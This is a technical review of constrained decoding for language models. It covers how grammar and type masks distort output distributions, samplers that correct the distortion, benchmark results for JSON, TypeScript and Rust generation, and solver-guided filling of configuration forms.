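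Enforcing syntax alone may produce few extra correct programs. In the *Parser Stack Classification* tests, three very small models each solved the same share of 160 Go problems with and without the mask when decoding greedily. On Spider, a benchmark of questions that a model has to turn into SQL, the grammar raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 21.1% to 21.2%. With GRID, Arjmandi reports a gain of 13 points on Spider for a model of the same size, but only about one point for a model with 7 billion parameters. GRID enforces syntax and also restricts table and column names to those in the database. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ in other ways, but it suggests that small models gain more from being restricted to real names than from having their syntax enforced.

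## How masking changes what the model writes

Even with a sound and complete checker, masking can push a model towards outputs it would rarely write otherwise. The checker tests whether a token can still lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token.

Suppose a library has four functions for opening files: `load_legacy_csv`, `read_csv`, `read_json` and `read_table`. A model is about to write one of these names, each of which takes two tokens. It gives `load_` a probability of 0.9 and `read_` 0.1, because most libraries in its training text used `load_`. After `load_`, the most likely next token is `table`, but this library has no `load_table`. The only valid ending is `legacy_csv`, which has a probability of 0.01. After `read_`, the three valid endings have a total probability of 0.9.

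| First token | Its probability | Probability of a valid ending | Product | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `load_` | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9.1% | 90% |
| `read_` | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 90.9% | 10% |

The checker allows both first tokens because both can lead to a real name. The model therefore picks `load_` 90% of the time, and the mask then blocks every ending except `legacy_csv`. As a result, 90% of programs call `load_legacy_csv`, which the model would otherwise have chosen less than 1% of the time. If the model generated programs without the mask and software discarded those with invented names, about 9% of the remaining programs would call `load_legacy_csv`.

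Greedy decoding has the same problem. It chooses `load_` first and ends with `load_legacy_csv`, which has a probability of 0.009, even though `read_table` might have a probability of 0.05.

Two of GreatGramma's designers had earlier found this effect in a real model. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed `00000` and any five-digit string starting with 1. Only 30% of the masked outputs ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only `00000`.

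### The general formula

Let h(w) be the probability that the model, writing freely after a prefix w, finishes with a valid output. Among valid outputs only, Bayes' rule gives the probability of token v after w:

p(v | w, valid) = p(v | w) · h(wv) / h(w)

*Attention Meets Reachability* proves this for any prefix with h(w) above zero. For `load_`, it gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, or 9.1%.

Masking in effect replaces h(wv) with 1 for every allowed token and 0 for every blocked one. It then divides by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens at that position. Over a whole output y, the divisions multiply:

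masked probability of y = p(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

The model's own distribution over valid outputs divides p(y) by h(start), which is the same for every y. Masking instead divides p(y) by the product of the Z values, which differs between outputs. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) identifies this variation as the source of the distortion. Masking favours outputs that pass through positions where the model gave most of its probability to blocked tokens. It multiplies the probability of `load_legacy_csv` by 100, but that of `read_table` by only 1.1.

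A small Z is harmless if every valid output shares it. For example, a model may be far more likely to begin with "Sure, here is the order" than with an opening curly bracket, so Z is tiny when the mask forces the bracket. But every JSON object starts with that bracket, so the relative probabilities of the objects stay the same.

### Sampling closer to the model's own distribution

Computing h exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is rarely feasible, so researchers estimate it or do without it. Writing n tokens takes about n calls to the model, so one full generation is a convenient unit of compute.

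Rejection sampling, which generates freely and discards invalid outputs, follows the model's own distribution exactly. It needs 1/h(start) attempts on average, which is about ten in the library example and far more in harder cases. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was asked for scripts that test the SQLite database, only 2 of 500 attempts followed the required grammar.

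*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, CARS, that reduces this waste and keeps the distribution exact. CARS runs the checker at every position an attempt passes through and records the probability of each blocked token. It then excludes those tokens from later attempts and lowers the probability of the prefixes that lead to them. In the library example, one failed attempt starting with `load_` rules out all the invented `load_` names, which hold 89% of the model's probability. The success rate per attempt then rises from 10% to 91%, and `load_legacy_csv` still makes up 9.1% of the accepted outputs. When generating test inputs for software, CARS brought the rejection rate down to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, or roughly 3 to 20 attempts per valid output.

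Park and colleagues' correction, ASAp, records the same probabilities but masks every output, so it never has to discard one. It first assumes that h is 1 for every viable prefix, so it starts out identical to ordinary masking. After one output starting with `load_`, its estimate of h for that prefix falls to 0.01, and the chance of choosing `load_` again falls from 90% to 8%. Once it has also produced an output starting with `read_`, that chance settles at the correct 9.1%.

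Real outputs have many more branches. Park and colleagues prove that ASAp's estimates converge to the true values, but on some of their 36 problems the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. ASAp's effect on correctness was also mixed. On one string-processing problem, it wrote a correct program 1,588 of 2,000 times, compared with 12 for masking. On another, it was correct 69 times, compared with 363 for masking, because ASAp converged slowly and masking happened to favour the model's most likely output.

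Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one masked output and repeatedly considers replacing it with another. In the simplest version, each candidate is a fresh masked generation. The sampler accepts it with probability

min(1, product of Z for the candidate / product of Z for the current output)

It therefore always accepts a move from `load_legacy_csv` to `read_table`, but accepts the reverse move only 1.1% of the time. After ten candidates, the share of `load_legacy_csv` would fall from 90% to 34%. Every output is valid, and each step brings the distribution closer to the correct one.

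The researchers tested whether this helps with fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer looks for bugs by running software on many variations of some starting inputs. They gave a fuzzer 100 SQLite scripts from each method and ran it for an hour. With scripts from the best version of their sampler, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 28.3% for masking and 29.9% for ASAp. With two steps, coverage was close to that of masking, so two or three candidates would not have been enough.

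Sequential Monte Carlo writes several outputs side by side, known as particles. After each token it weights every particle, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. With ordinary masking, the weight is Z, so a particle that has started with `load_` will probably disappear at the next token. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, improve on this in two ways, both for constraints that a finite-state machine can express:

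- Their mask takes account of the remaining token budget, so every output finishes in time. With ordinary masking and 16 particles, 4.6% of JSON function calls were still invalid at the limit of 128 tokens.
- They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. Software can calculate this simpler model's chance of a valid ending exactly and use it to guide each choice.

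The improved mask makes each token take 1.10 times as long as unconstrained generation, almost the same as ordinary masking. Adding the hidden Markov model raises this to between 3.1 and 10.2 times, after a few hours of preparation on a graphics processor. On Spider, ordinary masking with one particle answered 59.8% of questions correctly. Using eight particles raised this to 67.2%, and adding both improvements raised it to 69.1%, so most of the gain came from using several particles.

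*The Parser Already Knows* describes an approximation called SHIM that needs less computation. It trains a small predictor of h on 1,000 of the model's outputs for each grammar, using the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. During generation, it adds the logarithm of the prediction to each allowed token's score. On 12 of 14 grammars for bit operations, one version came closer than masking to the model's own distribution. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. SHIM was faster than masking because it avoided some long forced completions. But SHIM is not guaranteed to improve on masking, and on one of four SQL tasks its distribution was further from the model's own.

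| Method | Match to the model's own distribution | Generations per valid output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | no guarantee | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | exact | 1/h(start), about 250 for the SQLite scripts |
| CARS | exact | falls with use, to about 3–20 in fuzzing tests |
| ASAp | exact in the limit | 1, but early outputs are biased |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | exact in the limit | 1 for each step, plus the first |
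| Sequential Monte Carlo | exact in the limit | 1 for each particle |
| SHIM | no guarantee | 1, after training |

CARS and ASAp suit tasks that need many outputs from one prompt, because what they record about one prompt does not carry over to the next. For a single answer, a few particles or a trained predictor makes more sense.

Diffusion language models have a similar bias. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) shows that the bias builds up over the generation steps even when every step samples exactly from the valid options, and corrects it with sequential Monte Carlo.

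### Accuracy with and without a mask

Despite this distortion, masking should not make a correct answer less likely than it is in a single free attempt, provided the prompt and any reasoning before the answer are the same in both cases. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove this in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) from the formula for masked outputs. Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by the product of the Zs cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that the mask allows.

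The library example is consistent with this. If any of the `read_` functions would do the job, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time without masking and 10% with it, while retrying without masking until the name is valid succeeds 91% of the time.

Even so, some experiments have found large losses in accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. One set-up only asked for JSON in the prompt, while another enforced a schema whose only field was the answer. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

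Many of the lost answers were in replies that a program could not have used without repair. If only correct answers in valid JSON count, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, and on arithmetic it rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. Wrong answers in valid JSON rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of replies. This change is more serious because a program can detect malformed JSON and request another reply, but it will accept a wrong number.

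Ray's other main test is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, and every reply was valid with or without the mask. But the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures with the mask, the only error was the length of the meeting. For example, a request for 30 minutes became a 180-minute meeting.

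*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) reports a similar drop in Hermes-4-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Matveev tested 21 models on four documents, such as an order and an invoice, with ten runs of each. Hermes-4-405B got 92.5% right at the first attempt when asked for plain JSON, but 35.0% when the provider enforced JSON. It reached 100% after up to three rounds of corrections. With only four documents, each one accounts for 25 percentage points of the score, and the ten runs add little information because the sampling had almost no randomness.

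According to Nguyen and colleagues' proof, a mask that allowed the models' correct replies could not have caused either drop. Greedy decoding would not explain the drops either, because a mask leaves greedy output unchanged until the first invalid token. Instead, the engines may have blocked the spacing or field order that the models normally used, the tests may have accepted code fences that the mask forbade, or the prompts or serving software may have differed. Matveev suggests that the constraints forced the model onto unlikely tokens, which is plausible if the mask excluded its usual way of writing a correct reply.

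Asking for a particular format can lower accuracy even without a mask. In *The Format Tax* (2026), accuracy averaged 61.5% for free-form replies, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. So the prompt accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. The mask raised compliance with the format from 55.7% to 92.2% but again did not make the answers more accurate.

### Reasoning before a constrained answer

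A model that has to start with `{"answer":` cannot write out intermediate steps first. For a problem that takes several steps, this can matter much more than the distortion from masking. The obvious remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. CRANE, which Debangshu Banerjee and colleagues published in 2025, does this by adding grammar rules that permit reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that CRANE can preserve a model's reasoning while its output still follows the required syntax.

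Ray measured the benefit of the same approach on four small models.

| What the model had to write | Correct answers | Correct and in valid JSON |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, requested in the prompt only | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| an answer, with an enforced schema | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| a short explanation and an answer, with an enforced schema | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| free reasoning, then an answer in JSON | 40.7% | 40.7% |

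Each model was given only 20 problems of each type, so the gap between the last two rows is uncertain. Both rows are well ahead of the schema that allowed only an answer.

Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names, and compared reasoning inside a JSON field with free reasoning followed by a constrained JSON answer. Free reasoning was more accurate for five of six models, and raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 77.0% to 91.6%. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which fell from 78.4% to 73.5%. The comparison slightly favours free reasoning because a larger model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the answers. Results for reasoning inside JSON also varied a lot with the wording of the prompt.

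Using a second model call to extract the answer nearly doubles the number of tokens. A method called InWriting avoids this by leaving the mask off until the model produces its end token. The decoder then turns on the mask, and the model writes the answer as JSON instead of stopping. This added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

### When a mask improves accuracy

Masking the JSON answer raised accuracy for all six models in the last-letter test, by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, when the reasoning was held fixed. Chavan found that the gains can be much larger for a model that often gets the format wrong. In Matveev's test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 0% to 75% at the first attempt. SmolLM2-1.7B also gave more correct answers with Ray's schema, because its unconstrained JSON was often unusable. A mask usually makes little difference for models that already write the format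 reliably. At least 14 of Matveev's 21 models changed by five points or less, and enforcing schemas had little effect on the values in the Structured Output Benchmark.

The worst results are likely when the mask leaves no room for reasoning or blocks text that the model needs. Blocking needed text becomes a more serious problem with semantic rules, such as TypeScript's type system, because checkers for them are often incomplete.

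A mask can also enforce what is known about the answer, such as its length. Nguyen and colleagues required exactly four letters for four names, or eight for eight, which improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. The mask does not determine which letters are right, but it stops the model from writing too few or too many. Constraining the reasoning itself was less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on maths problems, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 6.6% on a set of competition problems.

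A constraint on the answer is safe only if the correct answer satisfies it. For school maths problems, the researchers allowed only non-negative whole numbers, which suited that test. If the correct answer were −3 or 2.5, the same mask would guarantee a wrong answer.

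## TypeScript programs that must pass the type checker

When models write TypeScript, the typed version of JavaScript, they break its type rules far more often than its syntax. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models and found that on average 94% of compile errors came from failed type checks and 6% from syntax. A perfect grammar mask would therefore have left nearly all of these errors.

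Other languages show a similar pattern. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that the most common compile errors across several languages, including C++, Java and Rust, were missing imports and parameters of the wrong type, followed by undeclared variables. A program can follow the language's grammar and still contain any of these errors.

An ordinary type checker cannot supply the mask because it judges only complete programs, so Mündler and colleagues wrote a checker for unfinished ones.

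### Finding a route to the required type

Suppose a model is writing a function that tests whether some text is a whole number:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` needs a string, but `num` is a number. The program can still become valid if the model converts `num` first.

| Next text | Grammar alone | With types | Reason |
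|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocked | blocked | a bracket is still open |
| `ber` | allowed | blocked | the program has no variable called `number` |
| `()` | allowed | blocked | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | allowed | blocked | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | allowed | allowed | it turns the number into a string |

Without a mask, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` and the program did not compile. With the type mask, it wrote `.toString()`. The checker works as follows:

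1. It reads the program one character at a time and keeps a list of the declared names and their types. Here `text` is a string and `num` is a number.
2. It works out which type the current position requires. The first argument of `parseInt` must be a string.
3. It lists the types that the unfinished expression could already have. For `num`, the only one is "number". If the program had also declared a string called `numText`, the list would include "string", because `num` could be the start of that name.
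4. It searches for a series of operations that leads from one of those types to the required one. Adding another number leads from "number" back to "number". Taking `.toString` leads from "number" to "function that returns a string", and calling that function leads to "string".

The search succeeds, so the checker allows `.toString`.

There are infinitely many types to search, because a function can return a function that returns another function, and so on. To make the search end, Mündler and colleagues skip types more complex than both the starting type and the goal, unless they lead to a basic type the search has not yet reached. Every route the search finds is real, so the checker is sound, but it is incomplete because the only route may run through a skipped type.

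The checker also enforces return values. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor, but no `return` for the case where the loop finds nothing. The checker prevented the model from closing the function without another statement, and the model added `return 1;`.

Most of the checker's gaps come from the size of TypeScript. The official compiler has about 427,000 lines of code, and the checker has about 11,000. The checker does not support user-defined classes, most imports, or calls to functions defined later in the program. It also requires some type annotations that are optional in TypeScript.

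Testing every token in the vocabulary at each position took more than five minutes per problem, so the decoder tests only the tokens it samples, as Li and colleagues' decoder does. For Gemma-2-2B, the first token sampled was valid 99.4% of the time. Across the six models, the checker increased the median time per problem by an average of 39% on one benchmark and 52% on another.

### Two experiments with opposite results

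The benchmarks were TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests. Mündler and colleagues report that type constraints reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Preventing every syntax error would have reduced that number by only 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% on average. The gain was 5.0% when the models translated Python functions into TypeScript, and 37.0% when they repaired programs that had failed to compile.

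However, the model wrote most of these programs with the checker off. Because the checker supports only part of TypeScript, the researchers imitated a full checker in two steps. The model first wrote a program without the checker, and the researchers kept it if the official compiler accepted it. Otherwise, the model wrote a new program with the checker on.

This procedure cannot lower a score, since a program that does not compile fails its tests anyway. But it gives each program that failed to compile a second attempt, and the paper does not compare this with an unconstrained second attempt. On HumanEval, 103 of Gemma-2-2B's 636 programs failed to compile. The second attempts raised its score from 29.1% to 30.2%, which is about seven more correct programs. Unconstrained retries would have matched this gain if 7% of them had succeeded. The model normally succeeds 29% of the time, although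 the problems where it failed to compile were probably harder than average.

In June 2026, Biagiola and colleagues reran the comparison with the checker running from the first token of every program. They tested the same six models at three temperatures, with ten runs per setting on HumanEval, and also tested the weakest and strongest models on MBPP. Generation without the checker passed more tests in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The gap was largest for Qwen-2.5-32B on HumanEval at a temperature of 0.1, where the model passed 82.3% of the time without the checker and 72.3% with it.

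Both papers tested HumanEval at a temperature of 1, so their pass rates there can be compared directly.

| Model | 2025: free | 2025: checker on failures only | 2026: free | 2026: checker throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 28.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 61.8% |
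| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 43.4% | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 74.7% |

The two sets of unconstrained scores differ by no more than three points, so the opposite results almost certainly come from how each team used the checker. In the 2025 experiment, the checker affected only 17 of Qwen's 636 HumanEval programs, all of which had already failed. In the rerun, it also affected programs that would have passed.

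### Valid code that the checker blocks

The checker rejects a lot of valid TypeScript. Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 HumanEval programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without constraints and that the official compiler accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

One of these programs counts the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Its main loop calls a function named `isPalindrome`, which the program defines further down. TypeScript allows this kind of forward reference, but once the model has written `is`, the checker allows only names that already exist, such as the built-in function `isNaN`. With the checker on, the model wrote `isNaN`, then defined a helper `isN` and never used it. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

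In other cases, the forced `isNaN` led the model to repeat the same text until it reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or five minutes. Mündler and colleagues had seen similar loops. When the checker stopped CodeLlama 34B from calling `.sort` on a number, the model wrote `.toString` and then an ever longer chain of string operations, which the checker allowed because each operation was well typed.

The model's probabilities support this explanation. At a temperature of 0.1, the model gave constrained programs significantly lower probability per token than free ones on an average of 22% of problems, and higher probability on only 2%. For Gemma-2-2B, the programs that ran out of time or tokens were especially improbable. On problems that it solved both with and without constraints, the probabilities were almost the same.

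Unfinished programs account for only part of the lost accuracy. For Qwen on HumanEval at a temperature of 0.1, 3.5% of constrained programs hit a limit before they were finished, compared with almost none of the unconstrained ones. About seven points of the ten-point loss come from programs that did not compile, including the unfinished ones and some where the checker crashed. The other three points come from programs that compiled but failed a test. Fixing the crashes would recover some of the loss, even without extending the checker to more of the language.

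Biagiola and colleagues argue that a checker cannot handle forward references one token at a time without backtracking, because whether a call to a not-yet-defined function is valid depends on what the model writes later. This argument may be too pessimistic. A checker could record that `isPalindrome` still needs a definition and block the end token until the model writes one, much as the current checker handles missing return values. It would also have to infer the function's type from how the program uses it, which could be difficult.

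A complete checker would avoid this problem, although masking could still change the relative probabilities of valid programs. *BenchCLAMP* (2022) had already found that constraints sometimes lowered accuracy, and attributed this to incomplete grammars that excluded some correct answers.

### Fitting the model and the checker to each other

One remedy is to train the model to avoid code that the checker rejects. Biagiola and colleagues used reinforcement learning to do this. They trained the model on the problems where none of its ten earlier solutions had passed, about a quarter of each benchmark. The table gives the share of programs that passed their tests at a temperature of 0.1.

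| Model and benchmark | Free, before training | Checker, before | Free, after | Checker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HumanEval | 35.7% | 32.0% | 32.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 50.4% | 44.9% | 48.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, HumanEval | 82.3% | 72.3% | 82.0% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MBPP | 79.5% | 70.1% | 80.1% | 76.3% |

Training recovered more than half of Qwen's loss on both benchmarks. For Gemma on HumanEval, the gap narrowed mainly because free generation became worse. Even after training, the models scored higher with the checker off in every row, though the difference for Gemma on HumanEval was not significant. The benchmarks included the training problems, so the gains might be smaller on new problems.

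The other remedy is to make the checker complete. This is unrealistic for TypeScript's types without giving up soundness, so Biagiola and colleagues tested the idea on the syntax of TOML, a simple configuration file format. Three models wrote 100 documents from descriptions, ten times each. The researchers then made the checker incomplete by banning features that TOML allows but does not require. The table shows how often the document exactly matched the reference answer.

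| Checker | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| complete | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| no comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| no space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| no optional spaces at all | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |

The complete checker raised Gemma's score by 54% in relative terms and Qwen-2.5-32B's by 2.5%, or one percentage point. The 80-billion-parameter model gained nothing because it almost never made syntax errors.

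Banning comments did no harm, but banning one optional space cut the largest model's score by 97%. TOML allows both `size = 1` and `size=1`, and the model presumably strongly favors the first. With the space banned, about 97% of its documents hit the limit of 512 tokens or 60 seconds. About two-thirds of the documents it finished matched the reference, which is close to the usual rate. The damage seems to depend on how often the model uses the banned feature, even if the feature is trivial.

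The TOML checker covers only syntax, so these gains may not carry over to types. There is some evidence that type constraints also help weak models. In *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025), about 74% of a small model's programs on one dataset initially failed to compile. Type-based pruning eliminated these failures and raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 24.1% to 37.9%.

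Designers can also build the checker around what a particular model tends to write. Kim and colleagues learn filters from a model's mistakes, and they let the filters block valid programs as long as the model's total probability of writing one of those programs is below a small threshold. The TypeScript checker does badly by that measure, because it blocks valid programs that make up about a fifth of everything Gemma-2-2B wrote on HumanEval. The learned filters worked unevenly on TypeScript, though, catching 99.3% of the faulty programs from Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 4.0% of those from Gemma3-12B.

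*Language Models Need Some Space* (Cesario, 2026) proposes changing the training text, the programming language or the model's architecture so that models' output varies less. For example, if every training file used the same spacing, a checker could probably enforce that spacing with little overhead.

### Current models and harder languages

Stronger models have less to gain from a type checker on short problems, and an incomplete checker can still make their results much worse. At a temperature of 0.1, only 1.9% of Qwen-2.5-32B's unconstrained HumanEval programs failed to compile, so perfect type checking could have fixed at most that share. But on 40 of the 159 problems, none of the model's ten solutions passed the incomplete checker. Current models probably make even fewer type errors on problems this easy, so I expect the rerun's result to hold for them too.

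Type errors are still common in harder work. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) tested frontier models on Rust, whose compiler also enforces strict rules about which part of a program may use or change a piece of data. The models had to translate C libraries into Rust in one task and use recently changed library functions in the other. In a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 produced code that failed to compile about 52% of the time on both tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex failed 46% of the time on the first and 65% on the second. The researchers chose tasks where compile errors are frequent, so these rates are not typical of everyday programming.

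A type mask would be difficult to apply to Rust. The relevant part of the Rust compiler has more than 600,000 lines of code, and the researchers know of no constrained decoder for it. Masking also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models generally do not provide in full, so they would have to run the checker themselves, as some already do for JSON schemas.

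Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues instead use the ordinary compiler while the model is still writing. For example, if the code so far ends in `let prio = tag.`, with the name after the dot missing, their software keeps the reference to `tag`, adds a placeholder that can have any type, and closes the open brackets. The compiler can then check the result as a complete program. If it finds an error that no continuation could fix, generation stops, and the model starts again with the error message.

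This approach makes the opposite choice from the TypeScript checker by giving up soundness during generation in order to be complete. A call to an undefined function like `isPalindrome` passes until the model finishes the file, since the definition may come later. The researchers proved completeness in Lean for a small language based on Rust, but argue for it only informally for Rust itself. Some dead ends get through, and the compiler catches them in the finished file.

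They compared this with the usual method, in which the model finishes a file, reads the compiler's messages and tries again. The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's results.

| Compiler feedback | C translation: failed to compile | C translation: passed tests | Changed libraries: failed to compile | Changed libraries: passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.8% | 32.0% | 51.7% | 43.3% |
| after each complete attempt | 7.5% | 61.0% | 6.7% | 85.0% |
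| also during generation | 2.6% | 62.3% | 0% | 86.7% |

Most of the improvement came from feedback on finished code, which any developer with a compiler can already get. Feedback given before the code was finished helped some other models more. On the changed libraries, it raised the share of GLM 5.2's programs that passed their tests from 53.3% to 71.7%.

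## C programs and product configurations checked by a solver during generation

A type checker cannot rule out division by zero in a C expression such as `16 / num`, because that requires working out which values `num` can have when the program reaches that line. Constraint solvers do this kind of reasoning. A solver takes a set of logical conditions and searches for values that meet all of them. For whole numbers x and y with 0 < x < 5, 0 < y < 3 and x + y < 4, the solver returns "satisfiable" and might give x = 1, y = 1. With the extra condition x = 3 it returns "unsatisfiable", because y would have to be greater than 0 and less than 1. It can also return "unknown", for example if it runs out of time.

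To use a solver as a checker, software turns the text generated so far into fixed conditions and treats everything not yet written as a variable. If the solver returns "satisfiable", the text is a viable prefix.

### Filling in a laptop order

The easiest outputs to check this way are forms with a fixed list of fields. Previti, Vandikas and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, describe a system built mainly at the telecoms company Ericsson. Their example is a laptop order with five fields and three rules:

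- A dedicated graphics card needs the extended battery.
- An i7 or i9 processor needs at least 16 GB of memory.
- Memory of 16 GB or more needs the extended battery.

A schema that only lists the values for each field allows 108 different laptops, of which 45 obey the rules. The system fills in one field at a time:

1. The solver finds every value of the field that some valid order still contains, given the earlier choices.
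2. If only one value remains, the software writes it without calling the model.
3. Otherwise, a mask restricts the model to the remaining values, and the model chooses one.
4. The software adds the choice to the solver's conditions and moves to the next field.

For the prompt "Generate a configuration for a gaming laptop", this gives:

| Field | Values in the schema | Values still possible | Written |
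|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | i5, i7, i9 | i5, i7, i9 | i7 |
| Memory | 8, 16, 32 GB | 16, 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Graphics | integrated, dedicated | integrated, dedicated | dedicated |
| Disk | 256, 512, 1024 GB | 256, 512, 1024 GB | 1024 GB |
| Battery | standard, extended | extended | extended |

Choosing the i7 directly rules out 8 GB of memory. Both remaining memory sizes need the extended battery, so the choice also determines the battery, three fields before the model reaches it. The solver accounts for such chains at every step, so the model can never reach a field with no valid value.

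Every finished order therefore satisfies the rules, and the system needs at most one model call per field. The checker is also complete, because the solver removes only values that no valid order contains. For this laptop, a grammar could list the 45 valid orders, but the largest problem that Previti and colleagues tested had 3,189 variables.

The evaluation used the open model gpt-oss-120b on 89 problems, including product configuration, scheduling and routing. The comparison method let the model propose values freely and used the solver only to accept or reject each one. The system, which finds the valid values first, was faster on most problems. It exceeded the 20-minute limit on one problem. The comparison method exceeded it on three and also failed on four problems with real-valued variables. In the median problem, the rules alone determined 51% of the values. Generating a complete answer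 and retrying until it passed was not competitive, even with the rules in the prompt.

The solver took a median of 1.1% of the running time, but the researchers had chosen problems on which it could repeat this analysis within their budget. Solving can take exponential time in the worst case, so the overhead could be far higher on other problems.

### Valid orders that ignore the request

If the customer asks for a standard battery but the model chooses the i7 first, the solver will later allow only the extended battery. The resulting order follows every rule but has the wrong battery.

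A second version of the system can undo earlier choices. Before each field, it asks the model whether any remaining value suits the request. At the battery field, the model should answer no. The software then adds the condition that the battery is not extended and undoes choices one by one, starting with the latest, until the conditions are satisfiable again. Here it has to undo all four. A standard battery requires 8 GB of memory and integrated graphics, and 8 GB requires the i5, so only the disk is still a free choice.

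Previti and colleagues compared the two versions on 98 requests for which the model had found at least one field with no suitable value. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, found that 90 of the first version's orders conflicted with the request, compared with 14 of the second's. All 98 requests were chosen for such conflicts, so these results don't show how often conflicts normally occur. In another test, on 35 requests that contradicted the rules, the second version correctly reported the contradiction for 33 and returned an order for the other two.

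Once the model has rejected a value, the software never tries it again, even if different earlier choices would have made it suitable. This keeps the search from running forever, but the system may report that no order fits when one does. The solver guarantees that an order follows the rules, but whether it fits the request still depends on the model's judgement.

The same gap exists in planning. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) also checks each token with a solver, which blocks impossible moves in a block-stacking puzzle. If the goal is to put block A on top of block B, picking up A and putting it down again is a valid plan, but it does not reach the goal. *SEM-CTRL* therefore adds a search that scores whole plans by whether they reach the goal.

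### Why programs are harder than forms

A form has a fixed number of fields, but a program can contain loops that run any number of times. No solver can give the right answer for every program, even once the program is fully written.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever divide by zero. If a program P contains no division, adding `16 / 0` after its last line creates a program that divides by zero exactly when P finishes. A checker that always detected division by zero could therefore tell whether any such P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether such a program finishes. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

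Designers of a checker for program behaviour must therefore restrict the language, choose an easier property, accept that the checker will sometimes give no exact answer, or combine these compromises.

### Null pointers and division by zero in C

AGDECODE, the system that Maghera and colleagues built, checks a subset of C for three errors: using a null pointer, dividing by zero and reading a variable that has no value yet. Their fragment that reserves memory and stores `16 / num` there contains two of them:

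```c
void foo(int num) {
  int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
  *x = 16 / num;
```

If the memory request fails, `x` is `NULL`. Code the model writes afterwards can't prevent either error, because both would happen before that code runs. But if the model had first written `if (x == NULL || num == 0) return;`, the last line would be safe, because the program would reach it only with a usable address and a non-zero number. The checker therefore has to track which conditions hold at each point in the program.

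It does this with an attribute grammar, which adds rules for computing information about each part of the program. Some information, such as the type of an expression, moves up the syntax tree, while other information, such as the list of declared names, moves down and from left to right. Ordinary attribute grammars need a complete tree, so AGDECODE puts a hole wherever the model has not yet written anything.

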